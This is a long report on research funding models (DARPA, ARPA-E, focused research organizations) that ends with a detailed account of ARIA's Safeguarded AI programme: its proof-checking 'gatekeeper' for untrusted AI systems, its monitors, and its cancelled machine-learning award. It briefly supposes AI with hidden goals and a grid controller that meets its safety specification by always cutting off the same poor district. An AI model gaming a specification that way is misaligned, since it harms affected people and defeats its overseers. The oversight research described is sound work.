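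### How a program runs

DARPA program managers usually come from universities or companies and stay for three to five years. They have no laboratory of their own and pay outside teams to do the research. Because they aren't building a career at the agency, they have less reason to choose safe projects. However, a manager may leave before a long program has produced anything.

A new program needs a case that can survive questioning. George Heilmeier, who became director in 1975, made every proposal answer six questions:

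- What are the limits of current practice?
- What is the current state of the technology?
- What is new about the idea?
- How would one measure success?
- What are the milestones and "mid-term exams"?
- How will the director know that the work is making progress?

An engineer who wants to halve a chip's power use can answer all six questions, but a researcher who wants to know whether AI systems can have hidden goals may get stuck at the fourth. Some directors have been less strict. Jack Ruina, who ran the agency in the early 1960s, cared more about scientific merit than immediate military use and encouraged managers to fund unsolicited proposals.

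Before asking for a full program, a manager can test an idea with a small grant, often called a seedling. In the 1990s a researcher named Jason Woo showed a DARPA manager a graph suggesting that an electrical property of silicon changed predictably with added germanium. The graph had only two points, and the manager told him, "two dots don't make a program". Woo faxed a third point the next day and got a small grant. The manager then called a scientist at IBM, learned that IBM was looking at the same effect, and gave the company around $2 million. Silicon-germanium later became part of mainstream chip production.

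In a full program, the manager often pays several teams to work on the same problem in different ways. One manager told Fuchs that he had persuaded the director to fund six teams because he didn't know which design would work, if any. If he funded only four and they all failed, the two he left out might have succeeded. Another manager had IBM and Lincoln Laboratory, a research center at MIT, compete on two versions of a chip material, and both versions worked.

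The teams then have to meet milestones. For example, a program in the 2000s to use light to send data inside computer chips gave teams nine months to build and demonstrate the basic devices. The teams that passed had two years to design networks linking the devices, with measurable targets every six months. A third phase prepared the technology for use outside DARPA. A team that missed its targets at a "go/no-go" review could lose its funding.

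Such reviews limit the money lost on a failing project, but they can also discourage work that takes longer than the review allows. Tony Tether, who became director in 2001, made much more of the agency's funding depend on them. He also often required universities and startups to join teams led by established companies. DARPA's total funding stayed about the same, but the share going to university researchers fell by nearly half, and computer scientists protested that the agency was abandoning long-term research.

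### Where the ideas come from

Many of the ideas come from the researchers, even though a manager with this much power looks like the central planner Hayek warned about. Professors and company scientists told Fuchs that the ideas were theirs and that DARPA had supplied money, credibility and contacts. The managers mostly agreed. One said he would never propose a program if researchers had no ideas for solving the problem, because he couldn't persuade the director to approve it. Managers created the program on sending data with light around a startup's work, after its founder had talked with them about it until they became interested.

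A DARPA program manager contributes knowledge of who is working on what. Leading scientists often guard their early results, so the manager may be the only person who knows that three of them are studying the same effect. DARPA requires the people it funds to present their work to one another at workshops. Two of the leading silicon-germanium researchers, who had never published together, learned of each other's results through these workshops. A manager can also bring together people who wouldn't otherwise meet. In the mid-1990s, one manager called a Nobel Prize-winning chemist into a discussion of carbon nanotubes, and the chemist arrived within two days.

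Other funders also take a DARPA grant as a sign that an idea is worth their attention. One manager thought IBM spent its own money on a technology because DARPA had backed it first. A professor said that the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US government funder of basic research outside medicine, usually provides a second wave of funding. This helps good ideas spread, but it can also spread a manager's mistakes. Another professor complained that companies at DARPA workshops told one another their plans and all ended up doing the same thing. Sharing results early therefore works against the purpose of funding several teams, which is to have them make different mistakes.

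DARPA program managers choose the direction, and researchers supply most of the possible ways to pursue it. Fuchs's *Cloning DARPA Successfully*, in Issues in Science and Technology, calls this approach "bottom-up governance" and contrasts it with officials choosing technology winners. The term slightly overstates the researchers' role, since the manager of the program on light required every team to use a process that ordinary chip factories could adopt, which ruled out some ideas before anyone could propose them.

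Work on the ARPANET, the computer network from which the internet grew, was divided in much the same way. In 1966 Robert Taylor, who ran the agency's computing office, decided that the computers it funded at different universities should be able to communicate. Lawrence Roberts came to manage the project. Paul Baran in the United States and Donald Davies in Britain had already worked out how to send messages in small blocks. The researcher Wesley Clark suggested putting a separate small computer at each site to handle the traffic, and the company Bolt Beranek and Newman built these machines. Graduate students wrote many of the rules by which the main computers communicated.

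Some of the universities didn't want to share their computers, so the network might have started much later if ARPA had waited for them to propose it. But Taylor's office didn't have to invent most of the technology, and anyone could check whether it had met its goal by seeing if the computers could exchange messages.

### Strategic Computing, 1983 to 1993

In 1983, DARPA tried to do for machine intelligence what it had done for computer networking with the ARPANET. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002) describes how the agency spent about $1 billion extra on computer research over ten years, under a single plan that covered chips, computer designs and AI software. The plan also included three military applications: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle.

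The plan was arranged in layers. Better chips would make faster computers possible, those computers would run more capable vision and reasoning programs, and the programs would go into the vehicle and the other applications. The applications' needs would determine what researchers on the lower layers worked on. Robert Kahn, who led DARPA's computing office and had helped design the internet's basic rules, cared most about the underlying technology. The agency's director, Robert Cooper, wanted applications that would impress the military and Congress.

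The program helped develop computers that use many processors at once, and it paid for progress in speech recognition and in vehicles that could follow a road. But it did not produce machine intelligence, and it never combined its layers as planned. The people building the vehicle had to give demonstrations on fixed dates and couldn't wait for other teams to finish their computers and vision programs. Kahn and Cooper both left within a few years. In 1987 a new head of the computing office, Jacob Schwartz, cut AI funding sharply because he thought other technologies were more promising.

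Roland and Shiman conclude that the goal was a good way to inspire and organize related research but didn't solve the problem of coordinating it, and they doubt that anything could have. As with the Gates Foundation's program to improve teaching, one can blame either the plan or the people who carried it out. More stable leadership would probably have helped, since a ten-year plan is a poor fit for an agency whose managers leave after four years.

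The bigger problem was the plan itself, which relied heavily on expert systems, programs that reason from human-written rules. Nobody knew whether more rules and faster computers would produce general intelligence. The AI systems of the 2020s came mostly from neural networks trained on huge amounts of data. These also needed faster computers, so the investment in hardware was wiser than the theory of intelligence behind it.

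The ARPANET's designers knew roughly what parts they needed, but Strategic Computing's designers had to guess, and they asked hundreds of people to build parts that would fit together only if the guess was right. A young research field runs the same risk if one manager coordinates all its work on an unsolved problem. It would be safer for the manager to fund several approaches that can succeed separately.

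### Which problems suit the model

In *Funding Breakthrough Research* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Fuchs, Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney tried to say where DARPA's methods belong. They thought the essential features were a flexible organization and program directors with real authority to design programs, select projects and manage them. They gave three conditions for using the model:

1. The research serves a mission, such as defense or cheaper clean energy, and isn't meant to advance knowledge in general.
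2. The technology is at an early point on its "S-curve". Many technologies improve slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach their limits. A new approach near the beginning often looks worse than the mature one it could eventually replace.
3. The existing system for producing innovations is inefficient, so that good ideas go undeveloped because companies and other funders overlook them or can't coordinate.

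The model is worth trying where these conditions hold, but they don't guarantee success. Strategic Computing arguably met all three. Goldstein has also warned against copying the model everywhere, telling the University of Cambridge that there is no evidence it would work well as a fund for general science and technology.

AI safety as a whole only partly meets the conditions. It has a mission, preventing serious harm, but no equivalent of the military to say which results it needs and then use them. The field is young, but placing it on an S-curve requires a way to measure performance. If researchers don't agree on how to tell whether a method would make a far more capable AI system safe, a manager can't distinguish a slow start from a dead end. AI safety fits the third condition better, because researchers are scattered among universities, nonprofits and competing companies that keep many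 of their results secret. A manager who knew them all could connect people working on the same problem.

Narrower problems inside the field suit a program manager much better. One example is building a device that detects tampering with AI hardware, like the one TamperSec has been working on. The likely users would be governments checking compliance with an AI treaty. A manager could pay four teams to build devices, hire a fifth to break into them, and drop any device that misses more than a stated share of attacks. The manager would still have to ask whether hardware companies were already solving the problem without help.

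DARPA controls only a small part of American research money, so a scientist it turns down can apply to NSF, the National Institutes of Health or a company. A foundation that supplies most of a field's grants should be more careful about giving one person as much discretion as a DARPA program manager has, or should pay for an open fund with different judges.

### Managers' discretion at ARPA-E

The best data on the DARPA model come from ARPA-E, an agency in the US Department of Energy that Congress based on DARPA. It made its first awards in 2009. Its program directors serve three-year terms, set technical targets and choose among the proposals they receive. An early program sought electric-car batteries that cost no more than $250 per kilowatt-hour, when the usual cost was $800 to $1,200. ARPA-E also asks outside experts to score every full proposal, so researchers can compare those scores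 with the directors' choices.

Goldstein and Kearney (2024) made this comparison in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*. They studied 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, of which ARPA-E had selected 31 percent. To see how often directors departed from the scores, they ranked the proposals in each program by average score. The battery program, for example, selected 9 of its 74 proposals. A selected proposal that ranked below the top nine counted as "promoted", because it would not have been selected on scores alone.

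Among 165 completed projects that ARPA-E had funded, 55 percent were promoted. The share would have been about 69 percent if directors had ignored reviewers' scores, so directors gave the scores some weight but not much. When two proposals had the same average score, directors tended to prefer the one reviewers disagreed about, particularly if at least one reviewer had scored it highly. They were also more likely to fund proposals that reviewers called "creative". A committee that ranks proposals by average score would miss many of these, because a proposal that one expert loves and another dislikes gets a middling average.

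The promoted projects did about as well as the others at producing scientific papers, patent applications and signs of commercial interest such as private funding. This is encouraging, but the margins of error are wide. The estimate for patent applications is consistent with promoted projects being anywhere from 20 percentage points less likely to 25 points more likely to produce one. Projects promoted despite a very low score from one reviewer were significantly less likely to lead to a patent application.

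Goldstein and Kearney also could not observe what became of the high-scoring proposals that the directors rejected. If review scores are weak predictors of success, choosing at random among competent proposals might have worked as well as the directors' judgment. To find out, ARPA-E could reserve some money in each program for proposals chosen at random from those that met a minimum standard, and later compare them with the directors' picks. Goldstein and Kearney disclosed that Kearney works for an investment firm that backs some companies ARPA-E has funded.

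Directors can also change or end projects after choosing them. In *Know when to fold 'em* (2020), Goldstein and Kearney used the agency's internal records to study how staff lengthened, cut back or ended projects. Staff made changes often, mostly to schedules, and responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that staff had cut were less likely to produce early results than projects that ended up a similar size without cuts. This suggests that staff usually cut weaker projects, although losing time and money could also explain some of the difference.

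The power to stop a project most distinguishes the DARPA model from an ordinary grant, but ARPA-E's projects grew on average. Across the 165 completed projects, the average length rose from 2.2 years to 2.7, and the average award from $2.1 million to $2.4 million. Program directors were probably being realistic about how long hard research takes. Still, a funder that copies the model should check how often its managers end projects.

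### Patents and business results

In a separate study, *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E*, Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues (2020) compared 25 startups that won ARPA-E awards in 2010 with other young companies. The 25 were part of a first group of 60 awardees, according to Physics Today's *ARPA-E can't reach the promised land alone*. The full sample of 1,287 US clean-technology companies founded between 2005 and 2010 also included startups that ARPA-E had rejected but publicly encouraged, and others funded by an older Energy Department office.

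ARPA-E had picked companies that were already ahead, so simply comparing them with the rejected ones would have been unfair. Before 2010, 56 percent of its startups had raised venture capital, compared with 18 percent of the rejected ones. Goldstein and colleagues therefore adjusted for each company's age, technology, and earlier patents and venture capital. They also repeated the analysis with only the companies that most resembled the winners.

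| Outcome | ARPA-E startups, compared with similar companies | Rejected applicants, compared with similar companies |
|---|---|---|
| Patents filed, 2011–2014 | About twice as many | No clear difference |
| Venture capital raised, 2011–2017 | No clear difference | About a tenth as much |
| Survival to 2019 | No clear difference | Less likely |
| Sale of the company or stock market listing | No clear difference | Less likely |

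The patent result is fairly strong for a small group, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 3.2 times as many patents. Startups funded by the older office had no such advantage, so government money alone probably doesn't explain it. ARPA-E's directors may have helped the companies invent more, or been good at spotting inventive companies. They may also have just encouraged patenting, since the agency advertises its patents.

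ARPA-E's startups had much better business results than its rejected applicants, but no better than similar companies in general. One explanation is that companies with unusually risky or expensive plans apply to ARPA-E, and the award lets the winners catch up. Another is that the directors turned down the weaker companies. The rejected companies in the sample had also agreed to let ARPA-E publish their proposals to help them find partners, so they may have been the ones most in need of money. With only 25 winners, a large effect on venture capital could have gone undetected. The data are consistent with winners raising anywhere from 30 percent less than similar companies to five times as much.

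ARPA-E's supporters usually cite larger numbers. The Association of American Universities (AAU, 2026) reports that ARPA-E has awarded $4.21 billion to more than 1,700 projects, and that nearly $15.2 billion in private investment followed. That is about $3.60 of private money for every public dollar, but some of it would have reached the funded companies anyway. The AAU's members also receive ARPA-E grants.

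The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) found that independent directors and active management create conditions for success but don't guarantee it. The National Academies have since begun another review, which may recommend continuing the agency or closing it. ARPA-E's final test is whether it changes how the country produces and uses energy, which could take decades. A foundation that adopts the model for a young field should also expect to wait a long time for results.

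### Focused research organizations

A DARPA manager coordinates teams at other institutions, but for some work no suitable team exists. A focused research organization (FRO) is a nonprofit startup that employs a full-time team for a limited period to build one defined tool, dataset or technology that other researchers need. Adam Marblestone, Anastasia Gamick and colleagues proposed the model in *Unblock research bottlenecks with non-profit start-ups* (2022). They envisioned budgets of $20 million to $100 million over about five years, with milestones fixed at the start, such as making a measurement ten times more precise or collecting a specified amount of data.

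The idea came from researchers who had run into the problem themselves. According to MIT, Marblestone was a scientist in a neuroscience laboratory there when he and his colleagues tried to start several large brain-mapping projects, which led them to think about what research funding leaves out. In 2021 he and Gamick founded Convergent Research, a nonprofit that helps start FROs, according to their *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* (2025).

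#### Work that suits neither a laboratory nor a company

The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, attributes the gap to incentives. University researchers advance by publishing, so they have little reason to join a large team on a project that may not produce a paper. A company has to earn a profit, which is difficult if its product is most useful when free to everyone. Large research centers can do this kind of work, but Marblestone and Gamick think these centers are poorly suited to quickly assembling engineers and scientists from several disciplines when somebody notices a new need.

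The dataset of 50,000 labeled software failures is this kind of work. The figures here are invented. Suppose an FRO has $30 million for five years. It employs 25 people at an average cost of $200,000 each per year, or $25 million over the five years, leaving $5 million for computing, travel and lawyers. Ten of the staff are engineers who investigate failures, eight build the software for recording them, four check the labels, and three manage the organization and negotiate with companies for access to private records.

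In the first year, two groups independently label the same 500 failures. If they disagree about a third of the causes, the director rewrites the instructions before anyone labels more. By the end of the third year, the team must have 15,000 labeled failures with an error rate below 5 percent, or the funder can stop funding the project. If the dataset reaches 50,000 failures, it will have cost $600 per failure, and anyone will be able to use it.

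A university laboratory could label the first 500 records and publish a paper about them. But its doctoral students would leave after a few years, and labeling the next 49,500 would do little for their careers. A company could finish the job but would probably sell access, and its rivals might refuse to share their records. If a group of universities could do the same work for $10 million, the funder shouldn't create a focused research organization.

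#### E11 Bio and other early results

E11 Bio, one of Convergent Research's first FROs, is working on a cheaper way to map the connections between brain cells. When a computer traces a cell's long, thin branches through a stack of microscope images, it can easily switch to another cell by mistake. E11 gives the cells different combinations of proteins that act as barcodes, so that software can recognize the same cell on both sides of a gap. In a 2025 preprint, its scientists and their collaborators reported that the barcodes made automatic tracing of the labeled cells about eight times more accurate.

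They tested the method on about 10 million cubic micrometers of mouse brain, a cube roughly a fifth of a millimeter on each side. A whole mouse brain is about 50,000 times as large. E11 has shown that an important part of the method works, but not yet that the method can map a brain at a price many laboratories could afford. Its team has learned how well the barcodes work in real tissue, which no funder could have specified in advance, but its goal was clear from the beginning.

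Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, has had its own FRO since 2023. Mathematicians and AI companies both use Lean, but neither had much reason to pay for all the dull work of maintaining it. Lean is a strong case for the FRO model, although it had an active community before the FRO began, so not all of its popularity is due to the FRO.

UIDP (2025), a network of universities and companies, reports that more funders are now trying the approach. In December 2025, NSF announced Tech Labs, a program to support full-time research teams outside the usual structure of university grants. Public money matters because few philanthropists can pay for many organizations at $20 million or more each.

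#### Limits

An FRO needs a goal that somebody can describe before the work starts. In AI safety, this could be a database of AI incidents, a set of tests that every company can run, or hardware for checking compliance with a treaty. "Find out how to make very capable AI safe" would not work as a goal, because nobody knows enough about the answer to plan five years of milestones. A set of tests that takes five years to build could also be useless by the time it is finished if AI systems can already pass all of them. An FRO in this area would therefore need a shorter schedule or permission to revise its goal.

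Datasets still need corrections and software still needs updates after the term ends, but the staff who understand them may have started looking for other jobs in the fourth year, just as some of Ford's BUILD grantees began cutting back in the third. The funder can plan for this by paying a university or a small nonprofit to maintain the dataset or software. It could also let the team form a company, though the company might then charge for what was supposed to be free.

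Most FROs are too young to judge. Convergent Research's oldest projects are only now finishing their five-year terms, and nobody seems to have compared an FRO with a group of laboratories given the same funding and goal. It will be easy to check whether an FRO met its milestones, but a better measure would be how many researchers who didn't help build its tool still use it five years later.

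## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

In 2023 Britain opened the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), modeled on DARPA. Parliament created the agency, and the government's science department funds it (Lewin, 2025, *Ex-DARPA director to lead UK moonshot factory ARIA*). ARIA based its second programme, Safeguarded AI, on one engineer's plan for giving AI systems mathematical guarantees of safety, and set aside £59 million for it over four years (ARIA, 2024, *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards*). Dozens of teams won contracts to carry out the plan. In the programme's second year, ARIA cancelled the £18 million award at the center of the plan.

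### What a Programme Director may decide

ARIA's Programme Directors, like program managers at DARPA, can redirect or end the work they fund. They usually serve three years, with a possible two-year extension, according to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026). A new director first defines an area likely to produce breakthroughs, then publishes a thesis explaining what a programme in that area should achieve and how.

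The director also runs project selection. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for proposals from that April, explains that experts inside and outside the agency assess the applications. The director draws on their views to make the choices and must justify them to colleagues.

### A proof instead of a test

David Dalrymple, who goes by davidad, is a software engineer who co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin. The Next Web (2024) called Safeguarded AI his brainchild. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, began with the weakness of ordinary testing. A company typically puts a finite list of questions to an AI model and releases the model if few enough of the answers are unsafe. The result is weak evidence about questions that aren't on the list. Skilled people who try to provoke bad behavior will find more problems, but they can't try everything either. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee of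 this form:

for every starting condition *C* in a set *I*, the probability of an unsafe outcome given *C* ≤ *p*

The set *I* can be infinite, so no amount of testing could establish this. It needs a proof, and a proof needs an exact description of the world in which the AI system will operate. For an AI system that balances supply and demand on an electricity grid, the work would go like this:

1. Engineers, with AI assistants, write a mathematical model of the grid, including its power stations, its customers and the ways equipment can fail. Where they can't put a probability on something, they allow for a range of possibilities.
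2. They write a safety specification in the terms of that model. In Dalrymple's example, there must be less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that the system harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.
3. An AI system searches for a proof that the grid controller meets the specification. A separate program, simple enough for people to verify, checks the proof.

The whole arrangement is called the "gatekeeper", and it lets a controller operate only if the proof passes. The AI system that searches for proofs can be very powerful and untrustworthy, because the checker will reject a false proof however clever it is. If the system finds no proof, the developers can retrain the controller until it is easier to verify.

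Dalrymple hoped that success in one valuable application, like electricity grids, might lead scientists to agree that people could get many of the benefits of advanced AI while using it only inside such arrangements. Governments and companies might then find it in their interest to accept that limit. In his simplified model, they would do so only if the approach could make the world safe enough for unrestricted AI in under 15 years and deliver more than 5 percent of unrestricted AI's potential value in the meantime.

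### Modeling the world and defining harm

Dalrymple wrote that most people considered such guarantees impossible or impractical. He designed each of the programme's three technical areas to answer one version of that doubt, beginning with the claim that nobody can formally specify what it means for a system to be safe in the real world.

One difficulty is that a proof about a model of the grid applies to the real grid only as far as the model includes what can go wrong there. If the engineers never considered an attack on customers' electricity meters, the controller may be unsafe even if the proof is flawless.

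Dalrymple's answer was to build a common language in which experts could keep extending and combining their models, instead of listing everything in advance. An epidemic model could then feed into a model of the power grid, since a lockdown changes when people use electricity. AI assistants would extract much of the material from scientific papers and data, and people would review every change. During operation, a monitor would compare incoming measurements with the model and warn of anything unexpected.

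Dalrymple also limited the first applications to systems that scientists already understand well and whose behavior isn't too sensitive to small differences in starting conditions. This makes success more likely, but success would prove less. An AI system that talks to millions of people could do harm by deceiving them, and there is no settled science of human behavior to put in the model. His plan mostly avoided this problem rather than solving it, by using powerful AI to produce narrow tools instead of releasing it to the public.

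The other difficulty is the specification, because somebody has to define "harm". A controller could keep blackouts below the agreed limit by always cutting off the same poor district first, and it would still meet the specification if nobody had counted that as harm. In response, the programme funded work on how people should choose specifications. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists six teams working on such social questions, including one on combining people's conflicting preferences about safety and one on AI that follows the law. Their work could make a definition of harm fairer and more widely accepted, but it can't guarantee that the definition is complete.

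These objections are good reasons to doubt that the method would work for AI in general, but weaker reasons not to fund it. Dalrymple pointed out that very little research money was going into such guarantees. The programme cost about £15 million a year, roughly a twentieth of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025, so most of the field's money would still be in other work if the programme failed. But it concentrated its money on one method, while the UK Alignment Project spread less than half as much over 60 projects that researchers had proposed themselves.

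### From a thesis to contracts

Dalrymple published his thesis in February 2024 and invited criticism. In response, he brought the first application projects forward so that future users could influence the tools. ARIA then turned the thesis into a series of calls for proposals, each covering one part of the design.

The first call was for mathematical theory. Innovate UK's *Safeguarded AI* puts the call's budget at up to £3.5 million for the first year, with 10 to 16 awards expected. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 projects, 15 active and 7 closed as of August 2026. Most of the teams were at universities, but a few independent researchers and small organizations also took part. Dalrymple planned to treat each project as a starting point and let researchers change problems every few months.

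The theorists were supposed to jointly produce a dissertation-length document defining the languages for models, specifications and proofs. They were due to hand it to software developers in September 2026 under ARIA's timetable, and in May 2026 the programme still aimed to deliver it. The theorists have produced separate results, such as an April 2026 paper by Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers on combining stability proofs for the parts of a system into a proof for the whole.

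Other calls followed in 2024 and 2025. ARIA (2025) offered £14.2 million to between three and six teams to build the software platform and its interfaces, with a decision after a year on whether to continue. Nine teams began studying possible uses for the applications area, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work.

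ARIA wanted a single new organization to do the programme's machine learning work. It would train existing AI models to write world models, reason about them, search for proofs and produce controllers that could pass verification. ARIA (2024) named the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as Scientific Director to support the effort. In April 2025 the agency offered a total of £1 million for up to five teams of one or two people to spend three and a half months writing a full plan. In June it opened the competition for the £18 million to everyone, including teams that had received no planning money.

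Applying for ARIA's single award took a lot of work. *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the June call, required 30 to 50 pages, of which up to 40 could be about the organization's structure, finances, security and governance. The host had to be a nonprofit based in Britain. Applicants had to show that other funders would contribute at least £3.6 million if ARIA chose them, and ideally that good researchers had agreed to join. The deadline was October 1, 2025.

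### How ARIA stopped the £18 million award

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from November 28, Dalrymple said that every leading AI model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he had expected for its date, and that measurements by the testing group METR had shown the same pattern. He now expected AI companies' ordinary models to acquire many of the abilities the new organization was supposed to develop, so an £18 million grant to develop them looked much less useful.

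With the deadline close, Dalrymple mentioned to ARIA's chief technology officer and to Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist, that he would more likely than not select no team. The chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple hadn't realized this was possible, but he quickly agreed. The chief executive, Ilan Gur, approved the idea in a call. Dalrymple gave no date for any of this, though his mention of the approaching deadline suggests late September.

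The £18 million went to the programme's tools instead. Early in 2026 ARIA also dropped its plan to pay for working products in two to four of the application areas, such as energy or transport. Those products were meant to demonstrate a safer way of releasing powerful AI than a general chat service. ARIA had thought developers might keep the riskiest models off the open market, but concluded that this was wrong. The first application projects continued to their planned end, and ARIA said it might extend a few of the best.

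Dalrymple became an adviser to the programme in the spring of 2026, after almost three years in charge. Ammann, who had worked on Safeguarded AI since before it began, succeeded him as Programme Director. ARIA left the contracts for theory and software unchanged.

### The second thesis and its precedent

The second thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), starts from a different problem. AI agents now write software much faster than people can check it. The thesis cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line biology program, a job estimated to take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. The programme would therefore build free tools that let large numbers of AI agents produce software along with proofs that it is correct.

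Ammann also judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The main goal of the second thesis is to make society more resilient, starting with software that attackers can't easily break into. In the first thesis, resilience was partly a means of making it safe to release more powerful AI. The programme no longer depends on governments or AI companies accepting limits on how they use their models.

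The precedent for the new plan is High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a DARPA program that Kathleen Fisher led before she became ARIA's chief executive in February 2026. HACMS took software that had been mathematically proved correct, including a small operating-system core called seL4, and used it in real machines, one of which was a helicopter with people on board. The verified parts withstood sustained attacks by experts. But the work needed to prove a program correct has always grown quickly with the program's size, and Ammann is betting that AI can change this.

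HACMS is better evidence for the second thesis than for the first. Engineers can define exactly what a program may do with a computer's memory and can hire people to attack it, but nobody can define harm to the users of a power grid so precisely. A proof about software still rests on assumptions about the hardware and the attacker, and Ammann accepts that people will have to check those assumptions and the specifications carefully.

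By December 2026 the plan of 2024 had changed as follows:

| Area in the 2024 plan | Doubt it was meant to answer | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Theory, software platform, interfaces and social questions | Nobody can formally specify real-world safety | Continues with the £18 million from machine learning |
| Machine learning | AI that provably meets a specification can't compete on cost | Cancelled |
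| Applications | Nobody would choose such AI over the ordinary kind | Second phase dropped; new projects in cybersecurity |

ARIA is paying £22 million for eight cybersecurity projects, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. They range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android phones. ARIA has also opened a continuing call, which Innovate UK's *ARIA* says offers £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team. These teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group attacks what they build. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* explains that the short cycles let teams raise their ambitions as AI improves. They also make the programme less dependent on forecasting what AI will be able to do in two years.

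### A quick correction or a failed forecast?

Supporters of the DARPA model can point to how easily ARIA changed its mind. A few people abandoned an £18 million commitment after one conversation and one call. If a committee had advertised the money, it might well have felt obliged to spend it, particularly after asking applicants to line up staff and other donors. The Gates Foundation was much slower to stop its small-schools program.

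This advantage is real but smaller than it looks. ARIA had warned in April that it might fund no team, and Dalrymple already expected that result. If he had followed the published process, ARIA would probably still have left the £18 million unspent, but a couple of months later. He had also assumed that he couldn't stop the process, and did so only after a colleague suggested it. His discretion probably mattered more afterward, when the programme could put the money into tools and pursue a different goal. Changing the goal goes further than emergent strategy, which keeps it fixed.

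Critics can point out that the design depended on a forecast that proved wrong in under two years. The thesis assumed that somebody would have to train AI models specially for this work, even though the programme existed mainly because general models were improving rapidly. By June 2025, ARIA had recognised that general models might make this training unnecessary. It asked applicants to measure what ordinary AI tools could already do and to predict how far general progress would improve the results. Their answers would have been a useful check on the decision to cancel, but ARIA stopped the competition without them. Dalrymple's evidence covered the 12 months up to November, so AI models had probably begun to exceed his expectations before he opened the competition.

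ARIA's withdrawal also hurt applicants. Teams with planning grants had been paid for some of their time, but the others had worked on their proposals for nothing. Some may have asked donors for pledges or persuaded researchers to consider leaving their jobs. ARIA had warned that it would make no award if it had confidence in none of the teams, but applicants had less reason to expect that it would stop wanting the work. A funder running such a competition could list in its call the developments that would make it withdraw, and promise to pay serious applicants for their time if it does.

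The cancellation also affected the rest of the programme, because Dalrymple had designed the parts to fit together, much as DARPA did in Strategic Computing. The machine learning organization was supposed to approve the requirements for the software platform in May 2026 and take over its maintenance in 2027. The platform's developers therefore lost their main intended user as well as their future maintainer. Ammann lists how the tools will be maintained in the long term among the questions she has yet to answer.

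It is too early to say whether ARIA was right to cancel. General AI models have become much better at writing code and proofs, as Dalrymple predicted, but they may not learn by default to produce controllers for physical systems with proofs of safety, because AI companies have less reason to train them for that. Ammann hopes to return to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve, but the programme ends in late 2027. Unless she does so before then, ARIA may spend the £59 million without finding out whether anyone can prove that an AI system running a power grid is safe.
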